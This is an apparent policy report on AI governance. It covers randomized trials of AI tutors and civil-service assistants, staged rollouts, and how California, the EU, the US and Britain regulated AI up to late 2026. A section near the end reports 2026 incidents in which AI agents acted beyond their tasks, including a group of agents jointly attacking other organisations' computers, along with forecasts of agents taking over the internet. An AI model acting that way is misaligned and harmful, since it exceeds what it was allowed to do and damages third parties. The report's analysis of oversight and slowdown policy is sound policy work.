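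Protecting whistleblowers would fill a gap in current law. California's SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risks only when they come from employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. An employee in another role who discovers that a model is dangerously good at hacking might have no protection for reporting it if releasing the model would break no law. American law protects railway workers who report any hazardous condition, and a bipartisan bill in Congress would extend similar protection to AI workers.

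Updatable definitions help only if strong rules depend on them, and they transfer power from elected legislators to officials. Winter and Bullock's best example of why they are needed is SB 1047, which set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the earlier model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. Earlier versions of the bill had a more easily updated definition. Legislators probably added the fixed figure to reassure small companies, which had reason to value the certainty.

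Securing a model's weights helps only if the developer keeps those weights private. Winter and Bullock suggest that the US government write voluntary security standards and require companies to meet them to win federal contracts. If similar open-weight models appear within months, security delays wider access to the model's capabilities only by those few months, though hospitals and banks may most need time to repair their systems then.

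Governments have done little, even though many of these measures appear to be good value. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way governments work. To build resilience, legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of schools and hospitals must act. In the United States, so many people can block each step that presidents often prefer to act alone. It is also "morally satisfying" to impose the burden on the companies that create the risk instead. RAND gives ministers a reason to act, arguing that a country good at managing AI incidents may gain a strategic advantage, including in adopting AI across its economy.

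### Do light measures suit the industry too well?

Companies didn't object to the basic idea of the Biden reporting rule, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. Winter and Bullock treat this as evidence that the burden was light. A critic could reply that the companies accepted the rule because it would have changed little.

But industry support doesn't prove that a measure is weak. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), Microsoft asks governments to require government testing of frontier models before release, and to consider placing the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. This goes further than Winter and Bullock's programme. Microsoft also wants governments to build on standards the industry has already developed, which could favour established companies over newcomers.

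The greater danger is that a light law will prevent a stronger one. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, though it had passed no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Winter and Bullock opposed the proposal because it would have eliminated options before anyone knew which were needed.

They advise people who want stricter rules to support their programme and keep campaigning for more. This is reasonable as long as the first law doesn't prevent a stricter one later. Legislators could help by stating in a reporting law what evidence would lead them to consider stronger powers.

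### Could governments abuse the new powers?

Winter and Bullock concede that officials with more power to regulate may use it when they shouldn't. To limit this risk, they rely on oversight by elected politicians, and most of their measures gather information or build skills instead of restricting companies. They left wider emergency powers out of the programme, even though a government facing a sudden catastrophe might want them.

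Their reason was that a government in control of highly capable AI could concentrate power in its own hands. As an example, they cited the US government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over a contract. In April 2026 they wrote that officials appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company for a lawful negotiating position. US courts have since disagreed about such designations. A reader commenting on Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence that June, which could make it harder to keep expert staff.

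Winter and Bullock also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. The idea is promising, but a government intent on abuse could choose the tests or ignore the results. Sharing test results also carries a risk, because an agency that sees a model's hacking results early could keep the flaws secret and exploit them. Keeping testers separate from the police and intelligence services would reduce this risk, though testers would still need a way to share urgent warnings.

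### What if capabilities jump?

Resilience takes time to build, and organisations are adopting AI while they are still vulnerable. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that the use of AI in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition either. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

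Suppose hospitals and water companies need 24 months to repair their systems, and criminals gain a dangerous hacking ability six months after a frontier model first shows it.

| What the government does | Months of exposure |
|---|---:|
| Starts repairs when the ability appears | 18 |
| Does the same, and delays wider access by four months | 14 |
| Starts repairs a year earlier | 6 |
| Starts a year earlier, and delays wider access by four months | 2 |

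Starting repairs early helps more than a four-month delay does. But the delay removes two-thirds of the exposure if repairs start early, compared with less than a quarter if they start late. A short restriction and a programme of repairs can therefore work well together. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Neither repairs nor insurance would help after a catastrophe that society could not recover from. Prevention would be the only adequate defence against losing control of a very powerful AI system, or against an engineered disease that spread faster than doctors could respond. A government that takes these possibilities seriously may also want the power to block a model. That power would not be a no-regret measure, because using it on a safe model would deprive people of its benefits.

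## How can governments roll out AI before its benefits are proven?

When schools, hospitals and public offices are slow to use AI, how much people lose depends on how well it works there, and there is little good evidence on that. A blog post by L O L G O P (2026), *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, reports that a Stanford review found only 20 of 800 studies of AI in schools could show cause and effect.

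### Four trials of AI in teaching

The clearest evidence comes from trials that assign AI at random, because the groups with and without it should otherwise be alike on average. Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 SD would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced the topic, had pupils work with the AI in pairs, and then led a discussion. Pupils in these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than pupils in the other classes, which the researchers equate to more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. Google was testing its own product,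 but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what practice on the same website achieves without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days.

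Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the University of Maryland had built a study assistant for its 40,000 students, but its provost asked for a test before the university offered it to everyone. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add the assistant to their courses. Among classes in the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence.

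These losses are hard to explain because, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If the assistant harmed only its users, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations each (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. It seems more likely that instructors changed how they taught, or that stricter graders happened to get the assistant.

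A larger university trial, with 7,200 students, found that AI tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Some classes, chosen at random, started using the tools immediately and the others a term later.

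### Why the results conflict

The trials tested different ways of using AI. In Sierra Leone, it was part of the lesson, and 69% of pupils in the AI classes used it for at least 12 hours. In Maryland, students could ignore it. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues found the same problem with an AI reading tool for younger children. Nearly half of the children who had no adult encouraging them never used it.

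The alternatives to the AI tutor also differed. Many Tennessee pupils without it used other maths software, whereas Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers. The same tutor could therefore make a large difference in one place and very little in the other.

Li and colleagues think their trial succeeded because instructors designed the tools themselves. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because it compared these tools with ordinary teaching and not with a tool designed by someone else. Google's standard product did about as well in Sierra Leone. Maryland's instructors could also choose the assistant's course materials and settings, but only two ended the term with it set to guide students instead of answering directly.

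Chance probably explains some of the conflict. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. A trial this imprecise is likely to detect only effects of about 0.33 SD or more, so it would probably have missed a gain as small as Tennessee's. The 1,763 pupils add less precision than their number suggests, because they were in only 48 classes and classmates share a teacher. Trials this imprecise also tend to overestimate the effects they do detect.

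People can also draw different conclusions from the same trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder emphasises a gain of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. A school district deciding whether to offer the programme should plan on the lower figure of 0.06 to 0.08 SD, because some pupils will always leave partway through.

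### How quickly findings age

Even a good trial measures a product that may soon change. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the Sierra Leone trial. In January 2026, while the Tennessee trial was still running, Khan Academy made its tutor open automatically, and it redesigned the tutor again afterwards. The Maryland assistant used GPT-4o, which was well behind the best models by the time the results appeared.

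Government evaluations can take even longer. Britain's Department for Business and Trade tested an AI assistant called Redbox from December 2024 to March 2025. Its report, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out 18 months after the test ended. At the recent pace, the best models improve in 18 months by about as much as they did from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Some findings should last longer than others. A count of a model's factual mistakes may be useless a year later, but the finding that struggling pupils rarely ask for help may still hold with a more capable model. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found that AI help after a mistake made pupils more likely to get their next attempt right, and that the most promising signs of lasting learning came when the help was built into the exercises. Governments should therefore test a particular way of using AI, then run a shorter test when the model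 changes.

### Do AI assistants save civil servants time?

Reports on office assistants also conflict. NHS England gave 505,000 staff access to Microsoft 365 Copilot after a trial with 30,000 people reported savings of 43 minutes per person per day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). If all 505,000 staff saved that much of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the total would equal the work of about 48,000 full-time staff.

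An earlier British government trial of Copilot found no clear rise in productivity. Staff liked it for summarising meetings and drafting emails, and it sped up some routine tasks but slowed down more complex ones, according to a Greek news report, iGuRu.gr's *Microsoft 365 Copilot δεν υπάρχει σαφή αύξηση της παραγωγικότητας* (2025).

Staff may like a tool that doesn't make them faster, and they can be wrong about how much time it saves, like the programmers in METR's trial. Even when a tool does save time, the public may not benefit. In one randomised trial, teachers saved time with AI but their students felt less motivated, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. Among teachers who were already weaker, students also scored lower on final exams, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. A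 hospital should therefore measure how long patients wait and how often staff make mistakes, as well as how many minutes a doctor saves on paperwork.

The effect on jobs depends partly on what managers do with the time AI saves. The NHS could use that time, equivalent to 48,000 staff, to treat more patients, or it could hire fewer people. A trial that measures only minutes saved cannot show which will happen.

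Effects on jobs across the economy are harder to measure, because nobody can randomly assign AI to half a country's employers. Researchers can compare young people's employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work with that in other occupations. If employment is worse in the first group, AI may be the cause, but so may higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom in technology companies. A government could get clearer evidence by introducing AI into its own offices in random order and comparing trainee hiring in offices that have it with hiring in those that don't yet, but this evidence would only cover public jobs.

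### A rollout across 100 offices

Governments often can't give every office a new AI system at once, so they can learn a lot by choosing at random which offices get it first. If the most enthusiastic offices go first, nobody can tell whether the AI or the enthusiasm caused any improvement.

Here is an invented example. A ministry wants to give an AI assistant to 100 benefits offices. It chooses 50 at random to start now, and the other 50 wait six months. It then compares how many claims each group processes correctly. The smallest effect that the comparison would probably detect is about

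2.8 × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the results across offices, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of offices with and without the assistant. The figure of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect.

Suppose *s* is 10% of the average office's output. With 50 offices in each group, the ministry could detect a change of 5.6%. It can detect smaller changes by using each office's past results to adjust for some offices always being faster. If this reduces the unexplained variation to 6%, the ministry could detect a change of 3.4%.

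Suppose each office spends £2 million a year on staff. A good assistant raises output by 5%, worth £100,000 a year per office, and a bad one lowers it by the same amount.

| Offices that start now | Smallest change the ministry could probably detect | Benefits lost in six months if the assistant is good | Damage in six months if it is bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | £5 million | none |
| 10 | 5.6% | £4.5 million | £0.5 million |
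| 50 | 3.4% | £2.5 million | £2.5 million |
| 100 | – | none | £5 million |

If the ministry waits without running a trial, it forgoes any benefits AI would have brought in the meantime and gets no evidence from its own offices. If all 100 offices start using AI at once, it has no other offices to compare them with. A before-and-after comparison could mislead it, for instance if a recession brought more claims in the same six months.

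Whether the ministry should start with 50 offices or all 100 depends on how likely the assistant is to be bad. Suppose the ministry would keep a bad assistant for three years without a comparison group, while a trial in 50 offices would show whether the assistant is good or bad. If the assistant is good, starting with 50 offices costs £2.5 million in lost benefits. If the assistant is bad, starting with 50 avoids £2.5 million of damage in the first six months and £25 million afterwards. Starting with 50 is therefore better if the chance of a bad assistant is above about 8%. The trial would very probably identify a bad assistant or a good one correctly, because an effect of 5% is well above the 3.4% minimum the ministry could detect.

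With only ten offices in the first group, the trial would do less damage if the assistant were bad, but it would miss a 5% effect about 30% of the time. A sensible compromise would be to start with ten offices for a few weeks to find obvious faults and then add the other 40.

### When to stop, and how to leave

Before a trial starts, officials should write down what results would end it, because staff who have spent months on a project will be reluctant to call it a failure. Xavier recommends setting triggers that automatically suspend a system, and sorting the system's uses by how easily people can reverse its errors. A bad meeting summary may only need correcting, but someone whose benefits are wrongly stopped may be unable to pay the rent, so a few such cases should be enough to suspend the system.

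Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. If officials examine new figures every month for six months, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 26%. With a 1% chance per check, it falls to about 6%. The ministry could use the stricter 1% standard for expanding the system early and a looser one for pausing it, since a pause of a few weeks does little harm.

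Stopping rules only work if the government can leave the contract. In *Governing with AI*, Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues warn that many governments lack the bargaining power to demand audits or avoid dependence on one supplier. They suggest that several governments buy together, as some did with vaccines, and insist on the right to inspect the system and take their data elsewhere. Contracts should also require suppliers to give notice before they change the model, so that officials know when to test it again.

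The right to leave early usually costs extra, like the other kinds of flexibility Collingridge wanted. Suppose a three-year contract costs £9 million, while a flexible one costs £10.5 million but lets the ministry leave after the first year having paid £3.5 million. The flexible contract is cheaper on average if the chance of failure is above about 21%. Régis and colleagues quote an estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail. That figure depends heavily on what counts as failure, but even a failure rate a third as high would justify the flexible contract.

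### Test first, then extend or withdraw

A government can apply the same approach to companies whose products it doesn't buy. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator first either allows a full release or limits the number of users. It then looks at the results and decides whether to extend the release or withdraw the product.

They prefer limiting the number of users to taxing the developer because developers and regulators may disagree about the danger. Suppose an AI service is worth £20 to each user, and the regulator expects it to do £50 of damage per user to other people, while its developer expects £5. If the developer only has to pay for damage afterwards, it still expects to profit, so it releases the service. A tax in advance would have to correct for the developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe, but a limit on users doesn't require this information.

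The best size for the test depends on what the regulator would learn. Suppose a test with 100,000 users would certainly reveal whether a service does more harm than good. With fewer users, the chance of finding out is the square root of their share of 100,000, so 1,000 users give a 10% chance and 25,000 give a 50% chance. Each user in the test costs society £10 on average, and knowing the truth is worth £1 million. The test's average value is then:

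- 1,000 users: £100,000 − £10,000 = £90,000
- 25,000 users: £500,000 − £250,000 = £250,000
- 100,000 users: £1 million − £1 million = nothing

With these figures, the best number of users is 25,000. This result depends on the assumptions that harm to society grows in proportion to the number of users, that even a small test has some chance of revealing that harm, and that any difference between short-run and long-run harm is a random error that averages out to zero.

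Many of AI's possible harms do not fit this assumption because they appear only over time or at large scale. With gradual harms, such as doctors' loss of skill, early results will always look too good. A chatbot that spreads false rumours might do little damage with 25,000 users and a lot once most voters use it. A test at the smaller scale would find nothing, and the regulator would extend the release with too much confidence. The model also assumes that the regulator can withdraw the product. If it cannot, a test has no value in the model, and the regulator should either allow or forbid the release. Open-weight models cannot be withdrawn once released, which is one more reason to treat them differently.

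Regulators already use regulatory sandboxes, where a company tries a new product on a limited number of users under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. The United States and Germany use them for self-driving vehicles, and the EU's AI Act provides for them too. Companies sometimes limit a release voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos so that the company could learn about the risks first.

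The spread of sandboxes shows that regulators like them, but it is only weak evidence that sandboxes protect the public. Companies apply to join, so those that take part are probably better prepared than their rivals and might have done well anyway. A fairer evaluation would admit suitable applicants at random when there are too many, then compare how many serious faults are found in the products of those admitted and those turned away. It should also count how often a test led the regulator to withdraw a product or change a rule, because a sandbox that only helps companies raise money may be good industrial policy but doesn't help the regulator decide what is safe.

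### Three objections

A pilot may become permanent by default because staff get used to the new system, the supplier lobbies for renewal, and nobody wants to admit a mistake. A government can reduce this risk with a sunset clause that requires a minister to publish the results before renewing the system. The University of Maryland had researchers in its education faculty run its test, and they published an embarrassing result. *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (Clark, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents the test as an example of slowing down to make better decisions.

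Another objection is that small trials miss effects that appear only when a whole system uses AI. If an AI assistant helps people in one town write better benefit claims, they may get more money. If the whole country uses it, offices may receive so many claims that everyone waits longer. To detect this, a government would have to give AI to whole regions instead of individual offices. But if regions vary as much as offices do, the smallest effect a trial could detect with ten regions in each group would be more than twice as large as with 50 offices in each group.

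Small trials also miss rare harms, just as 30 releases without a catastrophe can't rule out a sizeable risk of one. Officials therefore have to keep monitoring the system after the trial ends.

The objection about speed is harder to answer, because offices that adopt AI early may gain skills that others lack, and the benefits may appear only after offices reorganise their work. Hill (2026) recalls in *Why we need a Scaling State* that American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but got little out of them until the 1920s, when managers rearranged the factory floor. A six-month trial that adds AI to old routines could make a valuable tool look useless. Régis and colleagues also warn that if governments wait until they have removed every risk, public services will fall further behind private ones and lose public trust.

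Randomizing the order of rollout partly answers this objection, because the second group waits months, not decades. Meanwhile, the ministry can train staff in the waiting offices, as Google and Fab AI did in Sierra Leone when they trained all the teachers, including those who did not use Gemini in the trial. The ministry could also let some of the first offices redesign their work and compare them with offices that only install the assistant.

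In a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants, Hill's organisation found that 30% used AI at work, and that 59% of these, or about 18% of everyone surveyed, used tools their department had not supplied. In a department where staff do this, a trial of an official AI assistant would compare it with the tools they already use, so the trial might find only a small benefit even if AI helps a lot. The ministry should ask staff with and without the assistant what they use. It may find that the official assistant's main advantage is keeping confidential files off other companies' servers.

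Faster rollout can also widen gaps between the people it is meant to help. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. By the trial's estimates, a pupil one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, compared with about 0.06 SD for a pupil one SD below. A ministry that looked only at the average gain would extend the programme everywhere without noticing that it did little for the pupils who most needed help.

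## What happened when governments acted early on AI, and when they waited?

The evidence on acting early or waiting comes from governments that made the choice for their own reasons, because nobody can assign AI laws to governments at random. California, the European Union, the US federal government and the United Kingdom each took a different route.

### California rejects one law and passes another

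SB 1047, the bill at the centre of the 2024 dispute over evidence, would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the developers of the largest models. Those developers would have had to publish safety protocols and submit to outside audits, according to The Decoder.

Besides wanting rules based on evidence, Governor Gavin Newsom disliked the bill's design. In his veto message, he warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to everything a large model did, regardless of where people used it.

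Supporters thought Newsom had exaggerated the bill's burden. According to the newsletter thezvi, it mostly required developers to have, publish and follow a safety policy. Gizmodo reported that Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis. He also complained that Newsom faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

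Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill but favoured more disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessments. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. It has no oversight board or compulsory audits, but it uses a threshold based on computing power, the kind of measure Newsom had questioned a year earlier. The California Governor's Office gave the law's aims as public trust and continued innovation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

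The year of waiting mostly produced agreement on where to start. Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, as its head, Dario Amodei, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But SB 53 was weaker than the vetoed bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, 15 months after the veto. At 14 points a year, the best models gained about 17 points on Epoch AI's index in that time, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

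### The European Union legislates early, then delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by use and set demanding rules for "high-risk" uses such as analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loans. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations, and the EU adopted the law in June 2024.

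In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving businesses more time to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk rules (Euronews, 2025). Companies needed technical standards and guidelines to turn the legal requirements into working procedures, and the Commission wanted these to be available first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Leaseurope, a trade association, lists the new dates for high-risk systems.

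| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | In force since February 2025 |
| Two bans added by the 2026 amendment | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with full enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office since 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late |
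| Rules for high-risk AI built into products | Start on 2 August 2028, 12 months late |

The amendment delayed only part of the Act. The EU withdrew nothing already in force, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

The rules for frontier models kept to their timetable, which a critic of early regulation would not expect, since legislators wrote them last and about the least familiar technology. The delayed rules cover hiring, lending and other uses that officials had understood fairly well since 2021. They were late because writing standards took longer than planned, which is a problem of lead time more than of ignorance about AI. The rules for stand-alone systems will have taken 80 months from proposal to enforcement.

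The amendment is also a test of how easily a government can correct an early law. The EU took eight months to move a deadline and finished six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they had to, which gave an advantage to those that had held off in the hope of a delay. People whose job applications go through AI systems will wait another 16 months for the law's protection.

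### Washington cancels a safety review and revives part of it

In an October 2023 executive order, published by GovInfo, President Biden promised "robust technical evaluations" and careful oversight of AI, and required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Seventeen months later, he signed his own, which set up the voluntary testing described at the start.

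According to PPC Land, a trade news site, both orders follow the same logic, since each would let the government see powerful models before the public does. It reports that a draft of Trump's order allowed 90 days for the review. Trump was due to sign it in late May but postponed after objections from industry and from the investor David Sacks, and the final version allows 30 days. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for evaluating models. Nolan (2026) reports that critics feared officials were quietly deciding who would get a head start in the AI race.

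A government that waits for evidence should at least keep collecting it. The US government instead dropped a reporting requirement in January 2025 and began replacing it with a weaker one only after models had become much more capable.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from acting. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on most state AI laws in 2025, but in 2026 the White House again proposed that federal policy override them, this time as part of a national framework with no new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* records that Congress has not enacted the framework. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered a compromise that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption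 of state laws* (2026).

That September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described three bipartisan bills, none with enough support to pass:

- Obernolte and Trahan would make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, under the Commerce Department, and override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control.
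- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A strict bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the likely veto as a chance to pass a light law. He writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, which would prefer a light law anyway, but his assessment of the votes seems right.

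### Britain builds a testing institute and postpones the law

Britain opened the first national AI testing institute in November 2023 and left legislation for later. In February 2024 the Conservative government said that every country would eventually need AI laws, once people understood the risks better. The Labour government that took office that July promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. It had still not passed them in December 2026, when Jonathan Reynolds rejected a testing law.

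By then the institute's staff had learned a good deal from three years of testing models. But the reason for waiting had changed. Reynolds argued that Britain might lose access to the models if it passed a law, rather than that it knew too little about them. More testing can't settle whether that would happen, because it depends on how developers would respond to a law.

A government that says it is waiting for evidence should therefore name the evidence. If Britain had said in 2024 which findings would lead it to legislate, voters could now check whether the institute had found them. They could also see that the government's objection to legislating had changed.

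### The incidents of 2026 and the calls to slow down

From July to October 2026, companies, outside investigators and journalists disclosed incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had asked them to do, in the worst case attacking other organisations' computers. The incidents caused little damage, but they changed what the heads of AI companies said in public.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had a shared set of safety standards. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

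Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) started that day's announcements. It gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the worst incident, a group of AI agents had worked together on attacks unrelated to their task. Amodei reasoned that more capable agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

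Under his three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. By November, Amodei was proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

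Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody would have known how to use the time. The models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so studying them for such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument follows the economists' reasoning about option value, but it is weaker against early measures in general. Hiring testers and drafting a reporting law in 2023 would have been useful even though the models were harmless.

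The incident is good evidence that AI agents can behave badly. The forecast of a takeover of the internet is Amodei's extrapolation, which can be checked in September 2027. Critics also suspected his motives. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A slowdown could protect a leading company from its rivals. But the heads of those rivals, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, agreed with Amodei, and they had little to gain from protecting Anthropic's lead.

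### What governments did next

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Amodei's proposals, which included giving the government power to block dangerous models, as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. By mid-September, a bill to let officials shut models down was before Congress, and Anthropic was again asking for the government to have the power to block them.

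Trump called the issue a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, said companies could police themselves. Two weeks later, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, though it leaves room for later laws. Amodei called it only a start, while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

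The incidents therefore made the US government more willing to endorse outside scrutiny and to talk to China, but not to compel companies. The British government would not compel them either, and neither country had passed a binding law on frontier models by early December.

### Did early rules age badly?

Early rules have a mixed record in the United States and Europe. DeepSeek's cheap training run showed that SB 1047's fixed cost threshold would soon have looked dated. But harm from smaller models outside the law, the danger Newsom stressed in his veto, has not been the main problem so far. The worst incident of 2026 involved one of the largest developers, which SB 1047 would have covered, though nobody knows whether the bill's audits would have prevented it.

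The first draft of the EU's AI law left out general-purpose models, and legislators could add them only because they had not yet passed the law. If the EU had passed the draft within a year, it would have needed a major amendment almost immediately. Legislating slowly helped the EU cover frontier models, but slow work on standards delayed the rest of the law. Even the rules in force are partly unclear, including the duty to report serious incidents.

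### Did waiting produce the evidence?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends waiting to pass detailed AI laws. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to create serious dangers, but nobody could say what form they would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure rules first, so that governments could use what they learned to write better-targeted laws. By June 2026, he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models.

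This order of events makes sense, but disclosure laws did not supply most of the evidence. Amodei's main example is the hacking ability that Anthropic discovered in its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. California's law had been in force for only about five months. The evidence would probably have arrived at about the same time whether or not governments had waited, because it depended on how capable the models became. But governments could control whether they had experts to interpret it and a law ready to use. Britain had the experts, California had a limited law, and Washington was still rebuilding its review.

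Amodei also worried that even the new policies were at least a year behind the technology. If he is right, a government that waits for clear evidence and then takes two years to legislate will pass a law designed for dangers it has already faced.

### Evidence, alarm and laws written in a crisis

The timing suggests that politicians responded more to alarm than to evidence. METR's investigation of the worst incident, published on 26 August, already contained most of what they later reacted to. According to Berkowitz, the debate reached the wider public about two weeks later, when an Anthropic employee resigned and warned of possible doom. Amodei's essay followed within days, amid outrage in Congress.

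Alarm and evidence were related, since the employee and Amodei had both watched AI develop from inside a leading company. Evidence alone often fails to produce a law, because legislatures have many other things to do and the companies that would pay for a rule lobby against it. A crisis can overcome these obstacles by making the harm of doing nothing visible to everyone at once, so some people argue that rapid agreement on AI will need one.

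The chance to act can pass quickly. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for Congress to act before the elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited the tight timetable and other priorities. The alarm had come about seven weeks before polling day, leaving legislators little time to vote on anything new.

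Legislators writing laws in a crisis tend to aim at the last incident. After a summer of incidents involving AI agents, for example, they might require a kill switch, which would not stop copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency, as most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance provisions did.

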